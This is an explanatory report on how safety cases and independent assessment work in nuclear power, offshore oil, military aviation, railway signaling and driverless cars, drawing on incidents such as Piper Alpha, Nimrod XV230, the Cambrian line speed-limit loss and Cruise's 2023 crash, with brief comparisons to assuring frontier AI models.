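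The operator therefore claims no more than one failure in 10,000 demands for the computer and adds another system that fails no more than once in 100 demands. Because separately written programs often fail together, Sizewell B's second protection system uses magnetic logic elements and no software. The cap makes the plant more expensive, but it means the safety case does not rely on a failure rate that nobody could check.

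The rules leave some doubt about what each line of evidence proves. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the regulator, found at least three ways to read them: each line might be sufficient alone; the independent one might only probe the weak points of the other; or the first might concern the quality of the work and the independent one the safety of the product. Adelard also found little theory connecting particular checking techniques to the reliability of the resulting system, and the rules rest largely on the experience of the people who wrote them.

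### Piper Alpha and the move offshore

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a loosely fitted metal plate. The night shift did not know this and started the pump. Gas condensate escaped and exploded, the fire burst the gas pipelines connecting Piper to other platforms, and 167 people died.

The government had inspected Piper Alpha the month before the 1988 explosion. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. His 1990 report recommended replacing much of the detailed regulation with safety cases, and moving oversight of offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Under the 1992 regulations, an operator had to identify the hazards that could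 cause a major accident, show how it controlled them, and provide a refuge where the crew could survive until evacuation. A platform could not operate unless the regulator had accepted its safety case.

The old rules sometimes did harm because they were too uniform. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) describes a fire-fighting regulation under which a platform's limited water did less good than if it had been directed "where it mattered". An operator writing its own safety case could have planned to direct the water there.

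Zotov also says that the major accidents that used to recur in the North Sea have ceased since the change. British waters have had no second Piper Alpha, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds. They had one disaster of that size in the roughly 27 years between the start of offshore drilling and 1992. At that rate, the chance of none in the following 34 years would be e^(−34/27), or about 28%. Serious failures have continued. In 2012 a well on the Elgin platform leaked gas for more than seven weeks, and the crew escaped unhurt partly because the gas never caught fire.

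Reported leaks of oil and gas have fallen since the 1990s, which is better evidence because leaks are common enough to count. But the government changed the regulator as well as the rules, companies fitted new emergency valves to their pipelines, and the shock of 167 deaths probably changed behavior by itself. Nobody ran the comparison that would separate these causes. Habli and colleagues, who have spent years developing safety case methods, report that critics see no robust evidence that the method works, and add that industries adopt it because it looks convincing. *Safety Cases*, a paper on the same lack of evidence, proposes to establish what people need from a safety case and how the practice is supposed to meet those needs, and only then to measure how well it does so and at what cost.

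### The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2013), who had led the government's review of the accident, described it in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a talk at the oil industry's conference in Aberdeen marking the 25th anniversary of Piper Alpha.

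Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft based on the Comet airliner, entered service in 1969. Fuel, most likely an overflow from air-to-air refueling, reached a duct carrying air at about 400 degrees in a part of the fuselage where neither the crew nor any automatic system could put out a fire. Designers had created the danger in three steps: the original duct in about 1969, an addition to it in about 1979, and the permanent refueling equipment in about 1989.

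Since 2002, military regulations had required a safety case for aircraft like the Nimrod. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on the Nimrod safety case, and the defense technology company QinetiQ served as independent adviser. A Ministry of Defence project team finished it in 2005. It took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire hazard and prevented the accident.

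BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the Review's executive summary. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was both. At the 2004 handover meetings, the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not tell its customer how much remained. The ministry's team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable".

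QinetiQ was supposed to catch failures in BAE Systems' work, but it never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, and signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. At Newcastle, an outside checker found the flaw in the train door but thought he lacked grounds to refuse, and on the 737 MAX the regulator lacked important information. QinetiQ failed at an earlier and easier step, because reading the reports would have shown it that many hazards remained unresolved.

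Haddon-Cave traced much of the carelessness to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believe a conclusion tend to treat the argument for it as paperwork. The aircraft's safety record was also worse than people assumed. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had come to seem normal, and in 2004 a hot-air duct on another Nimrod had ruptured. None of the air or ground crew at the Nimrods' base had helped write the safety case, and few knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

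Cost-cutting and reorganization made matters worse. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes how the ministry's logistics organization pursued a 20% cut in costs while operations in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demands on the fleet. A 1998 review team had warned that Nimrod crews were overstretched, but officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The companies' first responses were guarded. BAE Systems said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, but uncertainty about exactly where the fuel came from does not excuse the unread reports. QinetiQ asked for time to study the review's report and promised to learn from it.

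A similar failure occurred outside military aviation. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod case with that of a butcher whose products caused an outbreak of food poisoning. His written hazard plan included physically impossible claims about cooling meat, and the inspectors missed them.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) still called safety cases invaluable when properly used. He wanted the ministry to keep them but rename them "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would look for what could go wrong instead of arguing for a conclusion they had already reached. He said they should be short and readable, concentrate on the worst hazards, and draw on the knowledge of the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also recommended an independent airworthiness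 authority and wanted the services or the regulator, not contractors, to write the cases.

Writing the safety case in-house can make sense even after a failure of independence, because outside consultants often know little about how people use the equipment, and an operator who buys in its safety argument may never think it through. Cullen had heard the same complaint about railway safety cases several years before the Nimrod accident. He had also heard evidence that auditors checked whether companies followed their cases but seldom whether the cases were any good. Independence is more useful in a reviewer who reads the argument and challenges it than in its author.

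The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. The authority's manual, *MASSC*, warns of the pitfalls found in the Nimrod case but still calls the documents safety cases, so the new name did not last. ONR reprints Haddon-Cave's list of failings for its inspectors and tells them that the list matches some of what they see at nuclear sites.

### Machine learning in nuclear plants

Adelard's 2021 study for ONR examined whether this system could cope with machine learning. It covered components such as alarms that recognize early signs of a fault, cranes that detect objects, and robots that inspect contaminated buildings. Adelard assumed that developers would finish training these components before use. It also thought general AI was a long way off, which dates the study.

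Adelard judged ONR's broad principles sound but hard to apply. Testing is difficult because there are so many possible inputs, and because a learned classifier can be right on two very similar images and wrong on one that falls between them. A correct result is therefore only limited evidence about similar cases. Production excellence normally means following established standards, and the standards for machine learning were immature. One standard, for low-speed automated vehicles, excluded learned sensors and required only about five tests. Independent checking is also difficult when part of the specification exists only as training data.

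The ALARP duty creates a further obstacle because a complicated component adds its own risk. According to ONR's study, an operator should therefore explain why a simpler system could not do the same job. A component that kept learning in service would also keep invalidating its safety case, and Adelard noted that ONR could refuse to allow it.

For systems that might be acceptable, Adelard proposed requiring more evidence as the danger and the degree of autonomy increase. Its illustrative grades run from 1, the easiest to assure, to 4, the hardest.

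| Importance to safety | Advises a person | Acts under supervision | Acts alone for part of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 (exploratory robot) |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 (automatic crane) |
| High | 3 (alarm for faults in the core) | 4 | 4 (reactor protection) |

The operator's understanding of the system would have to increase with the grade. At the lowest of three levels, staff would know how reliable the component was and how its reliability was measured. At the next, they would also know what the training data covered, so they could tell when the component was operating in conditions outside it. For example, a robot whose training data included no snow should not be used in snow. At the highest level, staff would be able to trace individual decisions in detail, which Adelard thought most commercial products of 2021 could not support.

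It recommended starting with systems that only give advice, and surrounding learned components with simpler monitors that keep the plant in a safe state if those components fail. Such monitors help less when the harm comes from what a system tells people, because no simple monitor can recognize every dangerous answer.

ONR has since moved cautiously. It made no technical changes when it reissued its guide to computer-based safety systems in December 2023. In 2024 it said that its goal-setting rules could already accommodate AI, and joined the American and Canadian nuclear regulators in publishing advice for developers on system architecture, human factors and safety cases. It has also put a new edition of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) out for consultation. The new edition keeps the safety case and the risk framework near the front.

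## Railway signaling and the independent safety assessor

Britain's nuclear inspectors read an operator's safety case themselves, but on the railways of Britain and the European Union, an independent safety assessor does much of that reading. The assessor is a competent person or body separate from the design team, usually appointed and paid by the project. Signaling needs this scrutiny because trains take too long to stop for drivers to rely on sight. Drivers depend on the signaling system, which sets how far each train may go and, in newer versions, enforces the speed limit.

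### Standards and hazard rates

Three European standards govern the engineering. EN 50126 covers the whole system, from listing hazards to setting safety requirements. EN 50129 covers electronic signaling equipment and its safety case, and BSI published a new edition as *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026). *NEK EN 50716:2023* (2023), from CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, covers software. It replaced EN 50128, which countries had to withdraw by the end of October 2026.

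EN 50129 splits the safety case into a generic product safety case for a reusable component, a generic application safety case for a set of components doing one type of job, and a specific application safety case for one installation.

For each hazard, engineers set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate of dangerous failures allowed. That rate determines the safety integrity level (SIL) of the electronic function that controls the hazard.

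| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | For one unit running continuously, once in about |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 11,000 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 114 years |

The European Train Control System, which sends speed limits to the driver's cab by radio, has a target at the top of this scale. Under its specification, quoted in RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the system may let a train exceed its safe speed or distance at most twice in a billion hours. At that rate, a thousand trains each running 5,000 hours a year would together have one such failure a century.

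As in aviation, nobody demonstrates such a rate for software. CENELEC concedes that no known method can show that complex safety software is free of faults. The level instead determines which methods developers must use to build and check the software. Those methods are the same at SIL 3 and SIL 4, even though the tolerable rates differ by a factor of ten.

### Three ways to accept a risk

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), known as the common safety method, sets out the process for accepting a change to the railway. Britain kept a version of it after leaving the European Union. The company making the change, called the proposer, first decides whether the change is significant, considering its novelty, its complexity, the worst credible failure and whether the change could be reversed. If the proposer decides the change is not significant, it only has to record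 why.

For a significant change, the proposer lists the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable in one of three ways. It can follow a code of practice, a set of written rules that the railway industry widely accepts for controlling that hazard. It can compare the new system with a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use, has similar functions and interfaces, and works under similar conditions. Otherwise it must estimate the risk explicitly and compare the result with criteria based on legislation or national rules.

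For explicit estimates, the regulation includes design targets for electronic systems. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that kills many people, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once it shows that the failure happens no more than once in a billion operating hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the target is once in 10 million hours. The proposer must also control design faults through suitable development processes, because the targets alone do not cover them.

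A frontier AI company could use a code of practice for some hazards. To prevent theft of a model, for example, it could follow established computer security standards. But no code of practice has a record of stopping a model from deceiving its users or helping someone make a weapon. The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it mostly describes how companies should assess and manage risk.

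The company might offer its previous model as a reference system, since millions of people may have used it without a known catastrophe. This comparison could support a minor update. It works badly for a model with new abilities, because the two systems must have similar functions and the new abilities are usually what people are worried about.

The remaining option is explicit risk estimation. The regulation requires the estimation method to reflect the system correctly, and minor changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different safety requirements. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are far from meeting that standard, for the same reasons that risk thresholds are hard to apply. Public authorities would also have to say how much risk is acceptable.

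The regulation has no fourth route for risks that nobody can estimate, so a proposer facing such a risk has to add safety measures until it can justify the risk. For an AI company, this could mean restricting the model to customers or tasks where its mistakes can do only limited harm.

### Who the assessor is and what it can demand

The regulation calls the assessor an assessment body. It may be a person, a company or a department, and it may even belong to the proposer's own organization if it meets the requirements for competence and independence. It can qualify in three ways:

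- A national accreditation body accredits it against ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, and extra criteria for railway work.
- The government, the safety authority or another designated body recognizes it against the same criteria. The recognizing body must keep checking it and can suspend or withdraw its status.
- The national safety authority does the assessment itself, keeping this work demonstrably separate from its other functions.

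Accreditation and recognition cover particular areas of competence, so a body approved to assess one part of the railway is not necessarily approved to assess the others. Unless the law designates an assessment body, the proposer chooses one.

The software standard also requires an assessor at SIL 1 to 4. The supplier or the customer may appoint the assessor, who may work for either but must be organizationally independent of the project team. The assessor must have access to all project documents throughout development, and can inspect the work, witness tests, judge staff competence and ask for more verification. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of AI models had far less access.

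The assessor has less power over the result. If developers use one of the standard's approved combinations of methods, the assessor must accept that choice and may check only whether they applied the methods correctly. Under the regulation, an assessment body may not tell the proposer which of the three acceptance routes to take.

The proposer can reject the assessor's conclusions, but must justify and document any disagreement. It then signs a declaration that all identified hazards are under control. The safety authority has to accept that declaration when deciding whether to authorize the system, and may ask for further checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. This nearly reverses the burden of proof in the nuclear industry, where EDF had to show that its cracked reactor was safe.

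A new assessor is not allowed to reopen an accepted assessment of the same system if the conditions of use and the criteria for accepting risk are equivalent. This restriction has a commercial purpose, because the regulation is also meant to open national rail markets to foreign suppliers.

For software, the explicit veto belongs to the validator, who is usually on the supplier's staff. Nobody may release the software for operation without the validator's authorization, and at safety integrity levels (SIL) 3 and 4 the validator may not report to the project manager.

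### The speed limits that disappeared

The Cambrian lines in Wales were Britain's pilot for the European radio-based system, which had fully replaced lineside signals there by March 2011. A computer called the radio block center sent each train its permission to proceed and its speed limits. The computer retained permanent limits through a restart but lost temporary ones, so a second system, GEST, kept a copy of the temporary limits and sent them again after each restart.

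Late on 19 October 2017, a train requested a stretch of track that it had given up and that the system had since assigned to another train. The conflict caused the radio block center to restart, as its programmers had intended. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year.

The GEST server ran three relevant pieces of software in parallel. One exchanged messages with the signalers' terminal and another with the radio block center. The third, the Operation thread, carried data between the other two. It had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database entry. No alarm sounded, because nothing monitored the Operation thread and the other two kept sending messages every half second to confirm that their connections worked.

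Because of this fault, GEST did not send the temporary limits to the radio block center, and the signalers' screen was not updated to show that they were missing. The screen still displayed the limits from before the restart, with green flags indicating that they were in force. The signalers were supposed to compare the screen with a printed list before letting trains run, and the two matched. The software should also have kept the button for resuming service disabled, but it did not.

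There were small clues to the fault. After a normal restart, the flags turned red, vanished and came back one by one, but the fault made them all reappear at once in green. Signalers were not required to watch for this difference. An error message would also have appeared briefly on a terminal in the equipment room, where nobody normally worked.

Three trains ran over the line the next morning, and their drivers reported nothing. The fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault. The restriction was meant to let people at a level crossing see a train in time to cross safely. At 80 km/h, they would have had only three-eighths of the intended warning time. Nobody was hurt.

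### What the safety justification and the checks missed

The specification required SIL 4 for managing speed limits, but GEST was designed only to SIL 2. The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), relied on the signalers' check to make up the difference. According to Norway's electrical standards body, NEK (2017), EN 50126 assigns SILs only to electronic functions, so a person's check cannot have one.

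Some illustrative numbers show why the check had to be independent. Suppose GEST fails to send the limits once in 10 million hours, the best rate in the SIL 2 band, and signalers catch 99 of every 100 such failures. Trains then run without the limits once in a billion hours, which meets the target. If one failure in ten also freezes the screen, the signalers cannot catch it, and the rate becomes

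10⁻⁷ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

about 11 times the target.

The screen therefore needed its own data path from the radio block center, but nobody wrote that requirement down. Engineers in France specified the software and a team in Spain developed it, probably without knowing that the two paths had to be separate. The hazard analysis considered an incorrect display and required the screen to match the data in the radio block center, but the test assigned to that requirement could not have shown whether the software met it.

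The safety justification also relied on another project. Ansaldo STS was adapting GEST for a French high-speed line, and the Cambrian safety report stated that the French version met its safety requirements, although the French design was still unfinished. Engineers on the French project later moved the temporary limits into permanent memory for operational reasons, which unintentionally removed the weakness. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change in Wales but thought the signalers' check made it unnecessary.

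The French version would not have met the definition of a reference system in the 2013 regulation, which came later. It had not been proven in service, and track maintenance staff rather than signalers entered the limits on the French line.

The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the problem. It raised an issue in its most serious category because it had not seen a full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo STS replied that GEST had no product safety case because SNCF, the French railway company, had not required one, and instead sent SNCF's comments on a document about the entire French signaling system. The assessor accepted these comments and closed the issue before the French system entered service.

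If the assessor had left the issue open, Network Rail, which owns the line, might have asked for more evidence. Its review panel had to approve the safety case, but RAIB thought Network Rail probably lacked the experience to examine the detailed requirements rigorously. Network Rail had also not asked the assessor to examine them critically. The body that checked compliance with European technical specifications did not have to look at GEST in detail, because those specifications did not cover it.

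The assessor asked the right question but then relied on another organization's review without finding out how much it covered. An AI evaluator would take a similar risk by accepting tests of an earlier version of a model as evidence about the version on sale.

### An investigation without blame

RAIB investigates to prevent accidents, not to establish blame or liability, and it states at the front of its reports that nobody should use them to establish either. In the Cambrian case it depended heavily on Hitachi, the company whose product had failed. Few of the original design records were available, so Hitachi reverse-engineered the software. It also built a replica of the system in France and ran further tests at RAIB's request. The replica reproduced the failure when Hitachi's engineers deliberately stopped the Operation thread, but not when they tried other faults.

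RAIB could still call database corruption only the probable cause, because staff had deleted the database and let the system overwrite its event logs while restoring service. They did this because neither company had told them what to keep. AI companies would need to decide in advance which records to preserve after an incident.

A no-blame investigation can leave questions of responsibility unanswered. RAIB did not try to find out exactly how Ansaldo STS overlooked the weakness. It reasoned that everyone's processes had since changed and that there would be little to learn from the answer.

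Shortly after the incident, staff began entering the limits by hand after every restart and sending a test train to check them. They later replaced this with a second restart, an independent check of the data log and daily checks of what trains were receiving. RAIB made five recommendations, including a technical fix, better safety processes at Hitachi and a mandatory procedure for Network Rail to follow when buying safety-critical software.

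RAIB cannot compel companies to follow its recommendations, but the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail safety regulator, makes sure that companies consider them and reports back. A year later, only the recommendation on Hitachi's processes had been implemented, according to ORR's progress letter, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2020). ORR had closed the recommendation on the technical fix by March 2024, more than six years after the trains ran without their speed limits, according to a letter with the same title (Stewart, 2024).

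### Machine learning on the railway

The current software standard marks AI and machine learning as "not recommended" at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A project can still record its reasons for using them and try to persuade the assessor, but CENELEC lists four problems that it is not confident anyone can yet solve. Gaps in the training data and small changes to an image that completely change its classification are also problems for nuclear plants. The other two are that developers cannot tell how much of the trained software their tests have exercised, and that they struggle to confirm that it learned the intended function.

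If a driverless train's safety case relies on a camera to detect people on the track and stop the train, that function is safety-related and the warning applies at any safety integrity level. If the camera only gives a driver extra information and the safety case does not rely on it, the developer has much more freedom. Many driverless metros reduce the need for obstacle detection with fenced tracks and platform doors.

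A draft amendment to the standard would leave these requirements unchanged but add guidance on AI in non-safety-critical areas and clarify how the rules apply to software development tools. EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), the Estonian standards body's notice of the draft, explains that the railway industry still lacks mature, widely accepted standards for verifying and validating AI in safety-critical uses.

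## Driverless cars and the evidence regulators accept for them

Machine learning already drives cars on public roads with nobody at the wheel, although the railway software standard advises against using it in any safety function. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles, according to an International Energy Agency estimate in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). These cars rely heavily on trained neural networks to recognize pedestrians and predict what other drivers will do. Their makers can't trace each decision to a written requirement, but they can count crashes, and one company's cars have now driven far enough for the count to be informative.

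### Recall afterwards or approval first

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own new vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no authority has to approve a vehicle before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can later investigate defects and order a recall. NHTSA acknowledges that its standards "were written for vehicles with human drivers". No federal regulation yet covers how well an automated system drives, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

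States fill part of the gap. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

The main federal safeguard is crash reporting. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and NHTSA uses these reports as a primary source of information about possible defects. In January 2025 the agency proposed a voluntary program in which independent assessors would examine companies' safety cases and safety management, but later withdrew it, according to Sidley.

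Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to approve a vehicle before it is used as a self-driving vehicle. The government may authorize it only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how each authorized vehicle drives. The government can fine that company and suspend or withdraw the authorization. Withholding safety information from the regulator is a crime, for which a named senior manager can be personally liable. The act also creates inspectors who carry out no-blame investigations, as RAIB does on the railways. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots before then.

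The United Nations has written rules that could apply much more widely. On 24 June 2026, its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for identical requirements under two treaties. Members of the 1958 treaty, including the European Union, Britain and Japan, recognize one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition and lets each country decide what to adopt. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

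UN Regulation No. 185, the version for the 1958 agreement, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. They adopt it automatically unless more than a fifth object within six months, so it should take effect at the end of January 2027.

The regulation requires a manufacturer to show that its system drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must submit to audits of its safety management, prove that its simulations are credible, record safety data in the vehicle and keep reporting on the system's performance after sale. It must also define the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive.

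The rules contain no numerical threshold for safe driving. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* show that the drafters chose to rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. The approval authority must therefore judge an argument, as Britain's nuclear regulator does. Switzerland asked whether a provision on authorities' competencies also applied to countries that only receive another country's approval, and Britain replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. One authority's mistake could therefore put a vehicle on the roads of many countries. In aviation, foreign regulators could at least ground the 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA.

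The drafters have also put off questions about learned systems. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed studying "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Japan worried that investigators might be unable to reproduce such a system's behavior or find the cause of an accident. The European Union's AI Act mostly leaves vehicles to sector rules like these.

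### UL 4600 and a company's safety case

The standard UL 4600 describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organization, first published it in 2020 for products that operate without human supervision. It lists many topics that the developer's argument must address, from sensors and training data to maintenance, computer security and the behavior of people near the vehicle, but it sets no pass mark or minimum number of test miles. A developer that claims its car can detect pedestrians might have to consider people in wheelchairs or Halloween costumes, and whether the training data included enough of them.

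UL 4600 also requires companies to test the safety case after release, using measurements called safety performance indicators. Suppose the safety case depends on the car losing track of a pedestrian less than once in a million encounters. The company then has to count how often this happens. A higher rate shows that part of the safety case is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

An assessor who is independent of the developers, but may work for the same company, checks that the safety case meets UL 4600. Approval means that the argument covers the required topics and is supported by evidence. It does not establish a crash rate, and US federal law does not require companies to use the standard.

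Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a safety case whose main claim is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. The safety case divides hazards into those from the vehicle's design, its driving behavior and the company's operations, and sets acceptance criteria for each group. Waymo checks every new version of the software against these criteria before releasing it. In one type of test, it compares the software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the road, to see how well each avoids collisions.

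Waymo has also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo itself decides whether all this evidence is enough to release the software, although an outside auditor has examined the remote staff who advise its cars in confusing situations.

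### RAND's 275 million miles

Companies could in principle skip the simulations and just drive until the record was convincing. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, calculated how long that would take. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule used for aircraft software, showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's rate is no higher requires about

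3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

A single death during testing would raise the distance needed to show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers to about 435 million miles. Showing that they are safer takes much more driving. If a fleet's true death rate per mile were 20% below the human rate, it would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence. A hundred cars, each driving about 220,000 miles a year, would take around 500 years to cover that distance.

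Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are about 70 times as common. People reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that driverless cars match that rate would take 3.9 million injury-free miles, or two months of driving for the hundred cars.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended other ways of testing, limited pilots, and regulations that officials would revise as evidence came in. They also warned that some uncertainty would probably remain when the public began using the cars.

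### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's figure. But RAND's calculation assumes no deaths, so reaching that mileage isn't enough to pass its test. In 2025, people died in crashes in San Francisco and Tempe, Arizona, in which other road users ran into Waymo cars.

At the 2013 death rate for human driving, about three people would die over 271 million miles. If a fleet had two deaths over that distance, its true death rate could plausibly be from less than a tenth of the human rate to more than double it. Waymo says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, and does not publish one.

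The injury data are far more informative. Waymo estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,020 crashes that injured someone. Its cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. Random variation in the number of Waymo crashes would put the reduction between roughly 79% and 85%, so the much larger uncertainty is whether the comparison is fair.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the federal reports, regardless of who was at fault. It calculates the human crash rate from police reports and estimates of total mileage in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Since people don't report every crash to the police, it assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the records.

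Without that assumption, the reduction would still be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%, a figure Waymo does not correct for unreported crashes. The choice of human drivers to compare against has a larger effect. Waymo's injury crash rates in Phoenix and San Francisco are similar, but the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the human rate in Phoenix, so Waymo reports a 71% reduction in Phoenix and a 90% reduction in San Francisco.

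The average also includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. British law and the UN regulation set a higher standard, that of a competent driver. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Its data are strong evidence that replacing ordinary driving with Waymo's reduces injuries, but they don't directly show that its cars meet the British legal standard.

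Waymo employees did this work. An earlier study that used much the same method, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), was also written entirely by Waymo employees. The research has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations.

The best outside check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American car insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged, including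 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

| Analysis | Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Airbag deployed | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | Reportable to police | 4.06 | 1.28 | 68% |
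| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | Any injury | not given | not given | 81% |

Smart Cities Dive reported the IIHS crash rates. Waymo pointed out in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that the IIHS figure for injury crashes is very close to the 79% reduction the company had calculated for its first 56.7 million miles. The agreement is encouraging because the two teams prepared the data differently. Results for individual cities were less consistent. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had little data.

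IIHS could check the analysis but not all of the underlying facts. The crash reports came from the companies, and the mileage came from Waymo, which discloses it voluntarily. Other companies don't, so the researchers could count 50 police-reportable crashes involving the robotaxi company Cruise but could not calculate its crash rate. A company with a poor record can keep its mileage private. IIHS considers the present system too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

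### What a software update does to the record

Waymo's record of 271 million miles covers many versions of its software. The company pools them because splitting the data would leave too few crashes for each version, but pooling could hide a bad update. Suppose a new version drove 10 million miles with twice the usual rate of injury crashes. It would have about 13 such crashes instead of 7, and the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.70 per million miles.

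Cars running the same software version also make the same mistakes. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because both misjudged how it would move while being towed at an angle. Two human drivers could have made that mistake too, but a software update can make an entire fleet safer or more dangerous overnight, which retraining one driver cannot do.

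Waymo answers that it tests each version before release and that the pooled record shows this process works. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on confidence in a development method, which Littlewood and Strigini showed can support only a limited claim about the next product. Regulators have not settled how much to recheck after an update. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed to UN experts in October 2026 that authorities audit how a company manages its AI, partly to avoid repeating the approval for each new model.

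### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, its normal response to a minor crash. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

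Pulling over is often the safest thing to do after a collision, but not when a person is under the car. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond to a crash.

Cruise's account of the accident damaged the company more than the software fault did. Cruise staff already knew about the dragging when they met officials from the DMV and NHTSA the next day. They tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. The DMV said it saw only the footage up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed, and that it learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise's initial written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

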